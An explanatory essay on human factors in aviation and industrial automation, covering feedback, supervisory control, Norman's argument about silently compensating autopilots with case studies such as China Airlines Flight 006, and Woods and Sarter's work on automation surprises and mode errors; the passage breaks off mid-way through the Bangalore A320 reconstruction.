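# Strong but Silent Automation and the Case for Communicative Feedback

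## Feedback, control loops and the supervisor of an automatic system

Automation is a machine or program that does all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Airliners, power stations, refineries and paper mills use it for much of their continuous control, while people set its goals and monitor it. This usually works well, but failures often occur when the machine reaches its limits and the person who has to take over does not know what has been happening. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have debated the reason for decades. Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, attributed the problem to automatic equipment that is powerful enough to take over a job but gives too little information to the people responsible for the result. The human factors researcher David Woods and his colleagues built a theory of coordination between people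 and machines around a similar criticism.

Both arguments take their central idea, feedback, from control engineering.

### The control loop

A household thermostat is a simple control loop. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, the desired state, and a thermometer reads the temperature of the room, the actual state. When the reading falls below the setting, the thermostat switches the heating on, and the next reading shows whether that was enough. These readings are feedback, which is information about the effects of actions and the state of a system, returned to whoever or whatever must control it. A heater on a timer has no feedback, so it burns as much fuel on a mild day as in a frost.

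An autopilot works in the same way, only faster. The pilot selects a heading or altitude, sensors measure the actual value, and the autopilot moves the controls to remove the difference. A flight contains several such loops, one inside another. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), an early and much-cited NASA paper, starts from the innermost, the yaw damper, which suppresses a side-to-side oscillation that is usually too quick for a pilot to control. The crew does not regulate this loop at all. The next loop is the moment-to-moment steering of the aircraft, which a pilot or an autopilot can do. Navigation comes after that, with a change of heading or height from time to time. The outermost loop consists of infrequent decisions, such as the original flight plan or a diversion around bad weather. Machines control the fast inner loops, while people work in the slower outer ones,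 where they have time to think.

The machine and the person need different feedback, and much of the later dispute depends on this difference. If a window blows open in January in the house with the thermostat, the boiler runs for longer and the room stays at about 20 degrees. The thermostat has all the feedback it needs and is working perfectly. But the householder has no sign that anything is wrong until the boiler is running at full power and the temperature starts to drop, because nothing shows that the boiler is working much harder than it did the day before. This is silent compensation, in which an automatic system corrects a growing disturbance without reporting that it is doing so. In a house the consequence is only a cold room, but it is much more serious in an aircraft that runs out of corrective power.

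### From controller to supervisor

A person who controls something by hand is part of the control loop. The eyes and hands supply the reading, and the brain makes the comparison. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Immanuel Barshi, 2024) gives the example of driving a manual car through stop-and-go city traffic. The driver can hardly avoid knowing what the car is doing, because the car does nothing without the driver.

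When a task is automated, the person's job becomes setting goals for the automatic system, watching it and stepping in when needed. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the term supervisory control for this job. The encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* quotes his strict definition, in which the human operator programs the computer "intermittently" and receives information from it "continually", while the computer closes the control loop by itself. Commands may therefore be rare, but the definition presupposes a steady flow of information back to the supervisor. Norman and his opponents disagree about whether real machines provide that flow.

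The supervisor of an automatic system still plans, programs the machine, monitors it, diagnoses trouble, intervenes, and learns from what happened. According to *Human factors of the high technology cockpit*, a paper in NASA's archive, pilots in advanced cockpits do less physical work but a great deal of mental work in planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring. However, a US presidential task force on airline crew size concluded in 1981 that automation of the new DC-9-80 airliner had changed the number of the pilot's tasks but not their nature.

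Supervisors of an automatic system are "out of the loop" because they no longer take part in moment-to-moment control, so they are poorly informed about the state of the system. Norman argues that physical isolation is tolerable so long as operators remain up to date on the critical states of the thing they control, and that the harm comes from mental isolation. His example, from Shoshana Zuboff's study of computerised workplaces, is a modern paper mill. The operators used to walk the floor, where they could smell, hear and feel the process. They moved to an air-conditioned, soundproof glass room above it, where the meters did not give them the same information.

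Such operators lack what researchers call situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A person can have the first without the other two. A pilot can read an altimeter correctly without seeing that the altitude is wrong for this stage of the flight, or that the ground is forty seconds away. Seeing those things requires a running picture of the whole situation, which takes time to build. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observes that operators who run a plant by hand may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. By the time they take over, they have made predictions and decisions about the process that will be useful later, whereas a newcomer would have only raw readings. She offers no measurements, but if she is right, someone who has been watching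 an automatic plant and must suddenly act within a minute will have very little understanding to act on.

### The equipment on the flight deck

Most of the evidence comes from airliners, because aviation investigates and documents its failures more thoroughly than other industries do. A few pieces of equipment come up repeatedly.

The autopilot moves the flight controls to reach or hold whatever the crew has selected, such as a heading, an altitude or a path down to a runway. On the aircraft that Norman discusses, it does this by turning the pilots' own control wheel, so they can in principle see what it is doing. The autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed or thrust.

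Pilots enter the route into the flight management system, a computer with a keypad and small screen. It works out the path and sends targets to the autopilot and autothrottle. By 1991 the three together could control an aircraft from take-off to the end of the landing roll.

All this equipment has modes, which are configurations that determine how an automatic system behaves and interprets inputs. The same number on the same dial can therefore mean different things in different modes. The flight mode annunciator, part of the instrument display, shows which modes are active, usually as a row of abbreviations. It is the cockpit's most direct indication of what the automation is doing.

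Some pilots in the period thought that this was enough communication. Harry Orlady, a retired United Airlines captain, discussed interviews with 92 pilots of advanced aircraft in Flight Safety Foundation's *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World* (1991). A few of them saw less need to talk to each other on the new flight decks. One said that the annunciator panel "does much of the communication", since it let him read what the other pilot was doing or planning to do. Orlady agreed that the panel did this, and did it unobtrusively, but noted that nothing confirms that anyone has received the message. Many more of the pilots said that good communication between crew members mattered more in the new aircraft than in the old ones.

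### How the problem arose

*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA report, traces the history of aircraft automation from a stabilising device that Hiram Maxim patented in 1891, before any powered aeroplane had flown. By the 1930s pilots considered an autopilot essential for long distances, and in 1933 the *New York Times* predicted that commercial flying would become automatic. The jets of the 1950s were faster and less stable than earlier propeller aircraft, so they needed more automatic control.

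Flight crews shrank as the equipment improved. Better radios made the radio operator unnecessary, automatic navigation did the same for the navigator, and in the early 1980s a new generation of airliners flew without a flight engineer, which cut the crew from three to two. Some aircraft of 1991 carried well over a hundred computers and microprocessors. In process plants, computers similarly took over normal running, while operators still handled start-ups and emergencies.

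Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry, of NASA's Ames Research Center, wrote their 1980 paper just before the two-person airliners arrived. They saw good reasons to automate. Microprocessors had become cheap and small, while jet fuel had risen from about 38 US cents a gallon in 1978 to 70 cents at the end of 1979. An analysis of one large American carrier suggested that a 3% saving in fuel could raise its profits by 23%. Some automatic devices had also plainly saved lives. After Congress required ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain, crashes into terrain fell dramatically.

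Wiener and Curry collected accidents and incidents in which automation had played a part, and concluded that the question was no longer whether a cockpit function could be automated but whether it should be. They suspected that cockpits might already be automated past the best point. Their evidence for this was a set of short case histories, which are striking, though they warned readers against inferring simple causes from them.

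In one case, a Pan American Boeing 707 was cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic when its autopilot disengaged so gently that the crew did not act until the aircraft was in a steep descending spiral. It lost 30,000 feet before they recovered. In the other, in December 1972, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami on a clear night when a landing-gear light failed to come on. Air traffic control sent the aircraft west at 2,000 feet while the crew looked into the problem, with the autopilot flying. The captain and first officer took out the light fitting to check the bulb and then struggled to reassemble it. While they did, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow spiral towards the ground. Nobody on the flight deck noticed that it had left its altitude, and it crashed in the Everglades.

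Wiener and Curry also listed research questions, and one is close to the subject of Norman's later paper. If an automatic system is about to change the configuration of the aircraft, should it make the change and inform the operator, or wait for approval? And should it give the reason? In 1980 aircraft informed pilots largely through alarms, and designers had kept adding them, often in response to the latest serious accident. The Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and caution alerts, and the 747 had 455.

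Three years later Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made a more general argument, drawing on the process industries. She argued that designers who distrust the operator automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including rescuing the process when it goes wrong. As the automation improves, these rescues become rarer and harder. She also noted the open-window problem, in which automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects, so that the trend stays hidden until it is beyond control.

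By the end of the 1980s the aviation industry was uneasy about automation, although its safety record gave little cause for alarm. US accident rates had stayed level or fallen during a decade of highly automated two-person aircraft, and Billings found no evidence that these aircraft had made flying less safe. He did see a new class of mishap involving problems in the interaction between the crew and the automation. In 1989 the Air Transport Association, the trade body of the US airlines, put aircraft automation first in its plan for improving safety through human factors. Its members had assumed that as much automation as possible was good, and the association wrote that "serious questions have arisen" about that assumption.

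### The diagnoses on offer around 1990

The most familiar diagnosis was operator error. Statistics attributed more than half of aircraft accidents to "human error", a label that, as Wiener and Curry noted, does not specify whether the human was a pilot, a controller, a mechanic or a dispatcher. If people are the weak component, the remedy is to train them better or to give machines more of the task, and engineers were strongly tempted to automate the error out of the system altogether.

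Critics of the new cockpits held that they had too much automation, which took people out of the loop, let their skills decay and left them with a monitoring job that they did badly. In a later paper of his own, Wiener wrote that the traditional advice to make humans the monitors of automatic devices needed rethinking, and that humans must return to a more active role in the control loop, with computers in support.

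Norman agreed with much of what these critics described but drew the opposite conclusion. He blamed poor communication between machine and operator, which he traced to automation that was not powerful enough to keep its crew informed. He thought a more appropriate form of automation would improve matters, but that removing some of the existing equipment might too. Billings took a position between Norman and the critics. He wanted pilots to keep an active part in the operation, and held that this required a continuing flow of information about it.

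The Everglades crash fits all of these diagnoses, which is partly why the argument lasted. The crew stopped watching their instruments, and Wiener and Curry classify the accident as a "failure to monitor". But only an autopilot made it possible for both pilots to attend to a light bulb at the same time, and it disengaged without their noticing. An altitude alert also sounded in the cockpit, loudly enough for the voice recorder to pick it up, so anyone who blames poor communication has to explain what, beyond a chime, would have been enough to inform the crew.

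## Norman's case: the fault is missing feedback, not too much automation

Norman presented his argument at a Royal Society meeting on high-risk situations in June 1989 and published it the following year. He accepted that automation had made flying safer and more fuel-efficient. But he held that the automation of the day had an intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over work that people used to do, but it could not deal with every abnormality or provide the running commentary that a human colleague would. The people in charge therefore tended to learn of a problem only when the equipment could no longer correct it.

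Norman based this argument on three aviation incidents, two of which involved an autopilot. He chose the other because it involved no automation, and he called it important evidence that automation itself was not the key issue.

### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco, when its outer right engine lost power. In Norman's account, the uneven thrust would have swung the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

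The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence from the flight data recorder in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). According to the report, the autopilot controlled roll only through surfaces on the wings. It could not use the rudder, which is the efficient way to counter a dead engine, and it could turn the control wheel at most about 23 degrees.

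| Time | Control wheel | Bank angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | centred | about level |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level, rolling right |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

Over the next three or four seconds the wheel returned to the centre and then turned to the right, which made the roll worse. The nose dropped to almost 70 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft rolled nearly all the way round. Forces of about five times gravity tore off large parts of the tail. The captain could not tell which way up he was until the aircraft came out of cloud at about 11,000 feet. Only two people were seriously injured.

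Norman wrote incorrectly that the crew was unaware of the developing problem. The flight engineer noticed at once that the engine was not responding, and he soon told the captain that it had stopped burning fuel altogether. The crew tried to restart it, but they did not know how much of the autopilot's limited corrective power the dead engine was using up. The case illustrates Norman's argument better than his own summary does, because the crew knew about the fault and still did not know that they were about to lose control.

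The NTSB instead named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his flight instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. His training manual recommended trimming the rudder and disconnecting the autopilot after an engine failure, but he left the autopilot on until the aircraft was already banking steeply and made no rudder correction before he lost control. The same engine had lost power at high altitude on two flights earlier that week, and those crews restarted it at a lower altitude and continued. The upset happened at 2:14 a.m. Taipei time, hours after the captain normally went to sleep, but the investigators found that the evidence did not support fatigue or boredom as factors.

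But the investigators also wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. They said that, apart from the falling airspeed, only the control wheel showed that the situation was getting worse, and the captain did not regularly look at the wheel.

The recorder data fit Norman's diagnosis up to 10:13:58 and the NTSB's after that, although by then the autopilot could make no further correction. Until 10:13:58, the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, showed nothing alarming, and the heading had changed by about four degrees in three minutes. A captain with a perfect instrument scan would have seen little besides a falling airspeed. Over the next 52 seconds, the attitude indicator showed a steepening bank to the right. The captain, who had fixed his attention on the airspeed indicator directly beside it, did not see this.

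### Forty minutes of nothing, then everything

A hypothetical controller gives a simpler example than the 747. Suppose its authority, meaning its power to control the process, is 20 units. A disturbance, such as one caused by a slow fuel leak on one side, starts at zero and grows by 0.5 units a minute. The controller applies an equal and opposite correction until it reaches its limit at 40 minutes. The flight path shows only the difference between the disturbance and the correction, which is zero until then.

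| Minutes | Disturbance | Correction | Visible on the flight path | What a person inherits on disconnecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 50 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 25 |

For 40 minutes this silent compensation keeps the flight path perfect. If the controller then drops out or somebody switches it off, its correction disappears and the pilot has to counter all 20 units at once. A pilot flying by hand would have pushed steadily harder on the controls as the same 20 units built up at half a unit a minute. Researchers call the late, abrupt handover a bumpy transfer of control.

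The row for 50 minutes is the most dangerous. The controller is still on and applying its full correction, but the path has begun to drift, by 5 units. A pilot who takes that drift as a measure of the problem will disconnect the controller to fix it, and the drift will grow to 25. The captain of Flight 006 did something like this. He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster and regain speed, unaware of how far the aircraft had already rolled or how much the autopilot had been doing to hold it.

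The controller continuously computes its own correction, so the equipment already has the number the pilot needs. A message at 5 units would arrive after 10 minutes and leave 30 minutes to respond. On the 747, a message sent when the autopilot had used a third of its wheel travel would have come at about 10:12:45, roughly two minutes before the captain disconnected the autopilot. In practice, a gust can require a large correction for a few seconds without indicating a problem, so a useful message would have to depend on both the size and the duration of the correction.

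### The fuel leak

Another of Norman's cases, which ended better, comes from a February 1987 report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary accounts from people involved in incidents. A three-engined airliner had just levelled off at 35,000 feet. The second officer, the flight engineer, told the captain that he was feeding all three engines from tank number 2, yet the level in tank number 3 was dropping. The captain sent him into the cabin to look at the wing. While he was away, the captain noticed that the control wheel was cocked to the right and had the first officer disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll, which confirmed that it was out of balance. The second officer came back and reported fuel pouring off the wing. By then the imbalance was about 2,000 pounds.

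The only sign that the autopilot was holding up the heavier wing was the slow turning of the wheel. All three men could have seen it, but for a while none did. The second officer mentioned an odd gauge reading even though he did not know what it meant, and this prompted the captain to investigate. Norman stresses that this early comment, though incomplete and puzzled, did more good than a correct diagnosis would have done later. It also changed the handover, because this crew disconnected the autopilot deliberately to test a suspicion, with the first officer ready at the controls.

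The flight engineer who spoke up held a job that automation was eliminating. Hazlehurst (2003) studied how three-person crews coordinated their work in the Boeing 727 and observed that automated control often removes one member of the crew, although designers seldom understand what made the crew perform well beforehand. He found that the flight engineer's part in the shared work had properties that were not obvious in advance. If so, automation can reduce the talk on a flight deck even when the autopilot gives as much feedback as before, because fewer people are there to speak. Norman could reply that a properly designed machine would make the engineer's remarks as well as control the fuel valves, though by his own account nobody in 1989 knew how to build one.

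### The captain who did not answer

Late on the evening of 17 June 1979, an Air New England commuter aircraft was approaching Hyannis, on Cape Cod, in fog, with the captain flying. The first officer called out the stages of the approach, including the height at which they should have seen the runway or abandoned the landing, but the captain acknowledged none of his calls. The aircraft flew into woods a mile and a half short of the runway. The crash killed the captain and injured the other nine people on board.

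The first officer had noticed that they were low and mentioned it. But the captain rarely answered, though the rules required it, and he often flew low. He had also just hired the first officer and, according to Norman, was president of the airline (Twin Otter World's *msn 245* lists him as vice president). It did not occur to the first officer that the captain might be incapacitated or, as Norman puts it, possibly even dead from a heart attack. The investigators believed that the captain's physical condition had seriously impaired him, but could not establish this conclusively.

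To show that this was not an isolated case, Norman quotes a United Airlines simulator study that the investigators had cited. Captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated while flying an approach. In a quarter of the runs, the aircraft hit the simulated ground. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and first officers were notably reluctant to take control. Norman does not give the number of runs, so the 25% is hard to interpret, but a four-minute delay on an approach is alarming even if it happened only once.

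Silence from a talkative captain would have alarmed the first officer immediately. This captain was normally silent, so the first officer could not tell from his silence whether he was flying the aircraft or unconscious. The crew of Flight 006 were in the same position with their autopilot, which gave no report either when it was correcting gently or when it was at its limit.

The case shows that a lack of interaction can cause an accident without any automation, but it does not clear automation of blame in the other two cases, as Norman wants it to. For Flight 006, the useful comparison is with the same flight flown by hand. The NTSB made that comparison and thought the captain would probably have been more alert to the growing asymmetry if he had been flying by hand, because he would have had to make the corrections himself. Here the automation did remove a source of feedback that hand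 flying provides.

Norman can accept this. He grants that automation causes many current problems and insists only that designers could have built it differently. The remaining disagreement is over whether to restore the lost feedback by returning manual control to the pilot or, as Norman proposes, by improving the machine.

The Cape Cod accident also fits "missing feedback" less neatly than Norman suggests. The investigators thought the steep descent and high airspeed should have worried the first officer regardless of what the captain did or didn't say. His instruments showed both, and the captain had not answered his question. He may also have lacked the standing to take control from the captain, who employed him, and better information would not have changed that.

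### The talkative first officer

Norman's best-known argument uses two thought experiments. In one, a captain hands control to the autopilot, and in the other, to the first officer, who flies by hand. To the captain, both are forms of automation, since someone or something else is doing the flying. If fuel starts to leak, the autopilot compensates and the crew will notice only by chance. The first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start to wonder why.

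The captain is out of the control loop on both flights, so that alone cannot explain why one is more dangerous. Norman says the difference is the conversation. He cites Edwin Hutchins, a colleague at San Diego who studied how teams navigate ships, for the claim that constant talk keeps a team attentive, trains its newer members and catches errors.

This is persuasive as an account of what first officers ought to do, but shakier as a prediction of what they will do. Norman's own Cape Cod case gives reason for doubt, because a human pilot flew the aircraft into the ground without saying a word. Fischer and Orasanu (1999) gave 157 male pilots from three US airlines short descriptions of incidents and asked how they would correct another pilot's mistake. They started from politeness theory, which predicts that people become more indirect when an error is obvious, because pointing it out challenges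 the other person's status, judgement or skill. If that holds on flight decks, the most glaring errors may draw the vaguest remarks. The NTSB reviewed 37 accidents and incidents between 1978 and 1990 in which it had cited the crew, and one safety issue it listed was how crews perform when the captain flies and the first officer monitors.

Norman's imagined first officer has an easier task because he is describing his own difficulty, which offends nobody, and he is holding the wheel. A better objection is that the two flights differ in too many ways. The first officer feels the growing force in his arms, can judge whether it is odd enough to mention, and can put it into words. The autopilot does none of this. If the flight with the first officer goes better, any of these three abilities could be the reason. Separating them would take at least two more flights, one with an autopilot that announces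 its effort and one with a first officer told to keep quiet.

Flight 006 offers a small real-life check on Norman's argument. The first officer told the captain that the airspeed was falling, but the captain was already watching it. He also said that the aircraft was banking right, but only as the captain was disconnecting the autopilot, which was too late. However, the first officer was not flying the aircraft, so he had no growing effort to report.

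### A wheel that turned in plain sight

Norman admits that, technically, none of his three cases involved a lack of information. The autopilots in the 747 and the leaking airliner worked by turning the pilots' own control wheels, so the crews could in theory have detected the problem from the wheels. He writes that the feedback was available but nobody attended to it properly, because no person or system had commented on it.

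One could object that if the wheel was turning in front of the pilots and they did not look, the fault would seem to lie in their attention and not in the feedback. There is plenty of evidence for inattention in general. Dismukes reports that a NASA team reviewed accidents that investigators had attributed to crew error, and that nearly half involved lapses of attention linked to interruptions, distractions or preoccupation with one task. The team also analysed 107 incident reports in which tasks had competed for the crew's attention, and counted 21 types of routine task that crews had neglected at a critical moment.

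Norman replies in a footnote. While writing the paper, he took part in an informal re-creation of the fuel leak in a full-motion 727 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The second officer in the simulator had read the report of the real incident but still failed to notice the wheel's position. Ordinary cockpit work drew his attention elsewhere, and the group concluded after analysing the session that the wheel was not a very noticeable cue anyway.

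This was a single informal run with no comparison, but it is the most direct evidence in the paper. Someone who knew what kind of thing could go wrong, and was presumably trying to do well, missed the cue, so it is hard to blame carelessness. If a competent, forewarned person misses a signal, relying on that signal is a design mistake, however visible it may be in principle. The real fuel leak supports the same conclusion, since the captain saw the tilted wheel soon after the second officer's remark gave him a reason to look around.

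The retort still has some force, though, because any message from Norman's better machine would also have to compete for attention. The captain of Flight 006 missed a 45-degree bank on an instrument next to the one he was staring at. We can't know whether he would have noticed a mild message about control effort.

In a footnote, Norman promises a careful replication of the fuel leak and a formal experimental study of the two thought experiments. It is unclear whether anyone carried out either. When he later returned to the subject, he mentioned no results from them, and the comparison between the autopilot and the talkative first officer still rests on plausibility.

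### Why the machines are silent

Norman gives two reasons for the missing feedback. One is that designers are insensitive to the problem. The other, which he considers natural, is that the automation itself does not need the feedback. A designer asked for a device to control some function, such as a household thermostat, has finished when the device controls it. Information for the people nearby seems optional, and nobody misses it as long as the device works.

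Norman answers that perfect equipment would need no operators, and therefore no feedback for them. People remain on the flight deck to deal with what the equipment cannot, so they need to be kept informed. He adds that in any complex task one should always expect unexpected events, even though their type will be a surprise.

Norman also distrusts piecemeal repairs. He says that new warning signals, better automatic devices, retraining and extra procedures are too often a sign that nobody analysed the whole system of equipment, crew, training and social structure. Pilots could have learned from the report on Flight 006 to watch the wheel after an engine failure, but that would not help them with a leaking tank. He objects equally to adding alarms that go off when a single instrument crosses a threshold.

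### Less intelligent or more so

Norman therefore concludes that designers should make automation either less intelligent or more intelligent, since the present level is the worst. He says little about the first option except that removing some existing equipment would improve matters. Presumably he reasons that simpler equipment leaves people doing more of the work, which keeps them informed.

Norman is interested in the other option. To report that it is compensating more than usual, an autopilot would have to monitor its own monitoring, which he calls a higher level of awareness. He concedes that any competent computer scientist could write a program to watch for excessive rudder or wheel correction, or for one particular kind of fuel loss, but the next problem will involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly. To notice in general that one tank is emptying while the engines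 are feeding from another, a machine would need knowledge of the aircraft's systems and a way to reason with it. It would then have to raise the matter as a colleague might, without becoming what he calls a nagging back-seat driver. He says that in 1989 nobody knew how to build a machine that could reason or communicate in this way.

Norman seems to have made the problem harder than it is. Both of his autopilot cases involved a controller using up a fixed amount of authority, and reporting that takes no understanding of engines or fuel. As the 20-unit example shows, the controller only has to compare its output with its limit, whatever the disturbance. Explaining the cause needs something like intelligence, but the second officer in the fuel leak could not explain it either, and his remark was still enough.

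"Intelligence" in the paper covers two abilities, controlling the process and keeping people informed about it, and Norman's claim that automation is "not powerful enough" depends on not separating them. Improving only the control would make things worse by Bainbridge's reasoning, which Norman says he accepts, because operators would have to step in less often but in harder situations. The equipment would also remain at an intermediate level until it could handle every abnormality. Improving the communication would help operators however capable the control is. Nearly everything Norman asks for concerns communication, which supports this reading, but it also means that his claim is easy to misread as a case for more automatic control.

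### Norman's later view

Norman reposted the abstract of the published version, *Problem of Automation* (1990), on a web page with a note, written fifteen years later, that the paper was still relevant, especially as automation moved into cars. He discussed the paper at length in *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), a keynote talk to a symposium on automated vehicles, but remembered it somewhat differently.

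In his 2014 talk, Norman summarised the original paper as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because its supervisors become complacent. It works as they expect for hundreds or thousands of hours, and when it fails they struggle to take over again. The original paper does describe a dangerous middle level of automation, but it hardly discusses complacency and attributes the danger to a lack of feedback from the equipment. The talk gives much more weight to human limits. Norman cites studies going back to the Second World War, without giving figures from them, to argue that people cannot supervise for long periods when nothing requires them to act. Their attention wanders, and it wanders more when the system is more reliable.

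The problem is harder in cars. A pilot at cruising altitude may have several minutes to respond before a crash and trains regularly in simulators, while a driver has one or two seconds and little training. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 90 feet every second.

Norman still recommends feedback. The automation should inform the driver as it compensates for road conditions and other traffic, and most critically when it nears the limits of its ability, information the crew of Flight 006 lacked. He suggests signals that need no continual attention, such as a vibration in the steering wheel or seat when the car leaves its lane, or beeps that quicken as a parking car approaches an obstacle. He warns that too many signals are worse than too few.

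But he no longer thought information was enough. In 1989 he wrote that physical isolation would be all right if the crew stayed up to date. By 2014 he thought that people stay up to date only if they have something to do, so the driver should keep making high-level decisions about where to go, where to turn and how fast to travel, while the machine handles the precise steering and braking. He called this collaboration, as opposed to supervision. This brought him much closer to Wiener and Billings, who had always wanted pilots to keep an active part in the operation. He was still enthusiastic about automation. He opened the talk by declaring himself a fan of the completely automated car, and he presented full automation as the cure for road accidents. He worried about the years of partial automation before then.

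## Woods's case: automation that is strong, silent and hard to direct

Norman wanted an autopilot that would show its crew how hard it was working. David Woods, of the Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory at Ohio State University, and his colleague Nadine Sarter agreed, and credited Norman with the point. But the cockpits they studied in the 1990s had a further problem. Besides holding an aircraft steady against disturbances, the equipment changed from one way of flying to another, sometimes without a direct instruction, and pilots lost track of what it was doing.

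Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report to NASA, drew on conversations with pilots and instructors, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. They had also seen physicians have similar trouble with computer-based equipment in critical care. In their view, people and automation control the aircraft together, and the accidents come from breakdowns in coordination between them. They rejected the two usual explanations, too much automation and human error.

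### What the three words mean

"Strong" refers to both authority, which can include the power to override people, and autonomy, the ability to act without an immediately preceding instruction. A yaw damper has a lot of autonomy because it works continuously without being asked, but very little authority because its corrections are small. The systems that worried Woods had a lot of both. On some airliners, for example, protective software can override the pilot when its sensor readings indicate that the aircraft is leaving the safe range of speeds and attitudes. The designers built in that authority, so the pilots never delegated it.

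Automation is "silent" in Woods's sense when the crew can't easily tell what it is doing or what it will do next, which he calls low observability. The word doesn't refer to noise, since airliners already had hundreds of alarms.

Automation is "hard to direct" when a pilot who wants it to do something slightly different has no quick way to make it do so. Designers commonly answer that the pilot can always switch it off. Woods and Sarter think this is a poor arrangement because either the automation does the whole job without using what the pilot knows, or the pilot takes over the whole job while the situation is getting worse. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) turned the complaints that automation is silent and hard to direct into two design requirements, observability and directability.

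The combination of the three properties matters more than any one of them. A yaw damper is silent and hard to direct, but nobody worries about that because it can't do much harm. A system's strength is useful when people can follow what it is doing and redirect it.

Pilots also put these complaints in the form of questions. Earl Wiener had collected the best-known ones: What is it doing? Why is it doing that? What will it do next? Sarter and Woods added "How in the world did we get into that mode?" They also heard questions that were more about directing the machine than getting information from it, such as how to stop it from doing something or how to get it to do what the pilot knows it can do.

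The 2011 blog post *Pitfalls of Automation* attributes the phrase "strong, silent" to a position paper that Woods wrote for the US National Science Foundation in February 1997. In January 1998 Woods and Sarter described cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct" when time is short. By 2000 they had dropped "sometimes" and wrote "strong, silent, difficult to direct". The 1998 wording is more careful, because an autopilot may be easy to follow in cruise but hard to follow during an approach.

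### How an automation surprise develops

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do what they expected. Woods and Sarter describe it as a process that begins unnoticed, when the crew's understanding of the equipment's settings stops matching the actual settings. A pilot may have made a wrong entry, or the system may have changed mode by its own logic. The flight continues normally as long as the assumed and actual settings produce the same behaviour. When they no longer do, the aircraft behaves unexpectedly and the crew starts asking questions.

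Woods and Sarter say that the potential for surprises is greatest when three conditions come together:

- The automation acts without immediately preceding directions from the crew.
- The crew have gaps in their mental model, meaning their understanding of how the automation works in different situations.
- The automation gives weak feedback about its activities and future behaviour in relation to what is happening outside.

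Each condition removes a different way for the pilot to keep track of the automation. A pilot who has just given an instruction expects a change and looks for it. Without an instruction, a pilot who knows the system well can still predict the change, and one who can't predict it may still see it on a good display. When all three conditions hold, the pilot can notice the change only from the aircraft's movement.

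Woods and Sarter report that pilots generally detect the mismatch from unexpected aircraft behaviour rather than from the displays that show the state of the automation. For instance, the aircraft may fly past the point where it should have started down, or go through the altitude where it should have levelled off.

The mismatch is hard to discover from the displays for two reasons. The flight mode annunciator names the active modes, but the pilot has to work out what they imply for the next few minutes. The pilot also has to look at it at the right moment. Sarter and Woods point out that for much of a trip, flying changes too slowly for anyone to need to watch the annunciations continuously, so pilots look when they expect a change. Someone with a mistaken idea of the system will look at the wrong times. One pilot told Woods and Sarter that changes could always sneak in "unless you stare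 at it". The pilot who praised the annunciator to Orlady's interviewers could also be right, since the panel is useful to someone who already knows what to look for.

A crew that discovers a problem from the aircraft's behaviour has less time to correct it. Suppose an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute fails to level off, and the crew notice eight seconds later, when it is 200 feet too low. If the target altitude was 10,000 feet, they have broken an air traffic control clearance, but if it was 700 feet above the ground, they have 20 seconds before impact.

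In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and found that a pilot had about three automation surprises a year on average, and that the consequences were rarely serious. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. If those cases are typical, an average pilot gets into such a state less than once every three years. Woods and Sarter had expected something like this. They describe a funnel in which simulators reveal many coordination problems, ordinary flying produces some of them without significant results, and a few contribute to near misses and accidents.

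### One mode error, step by step

A mode error happens when someone carries out an intention in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another. Early research on mode errors dealt with word processors and similar devices, which acted only in response to the user. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) used the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore to show how aircraft automation made the consequences of mode errors more serious.

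The A320 had a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the automation holds the selected speed by adjusting the angle of the nose. With the engines at idle, the aircraft can keep its speed only by losing height. In some other modes the engines hold the speed, so power increases if the aircraft slows down. Open descent also does not apply altitude limits that the crew have programmed. It is therefore reasonable to use high up but dangerous close to the ground.

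Sarter and Woods list three ways of getting into it. A pilot can select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob, or can pull the speed knob while the aircraft is in another mode, called expedite. The remaining route requires no pull at all. If the aircraft is already levelling off at a selected altitude, merely selecting a lower one is enough. They reconstruct the accident like this:

1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude the crew had selected earlier. The automation then entered its altitude acquisition phase, in which it levels off.
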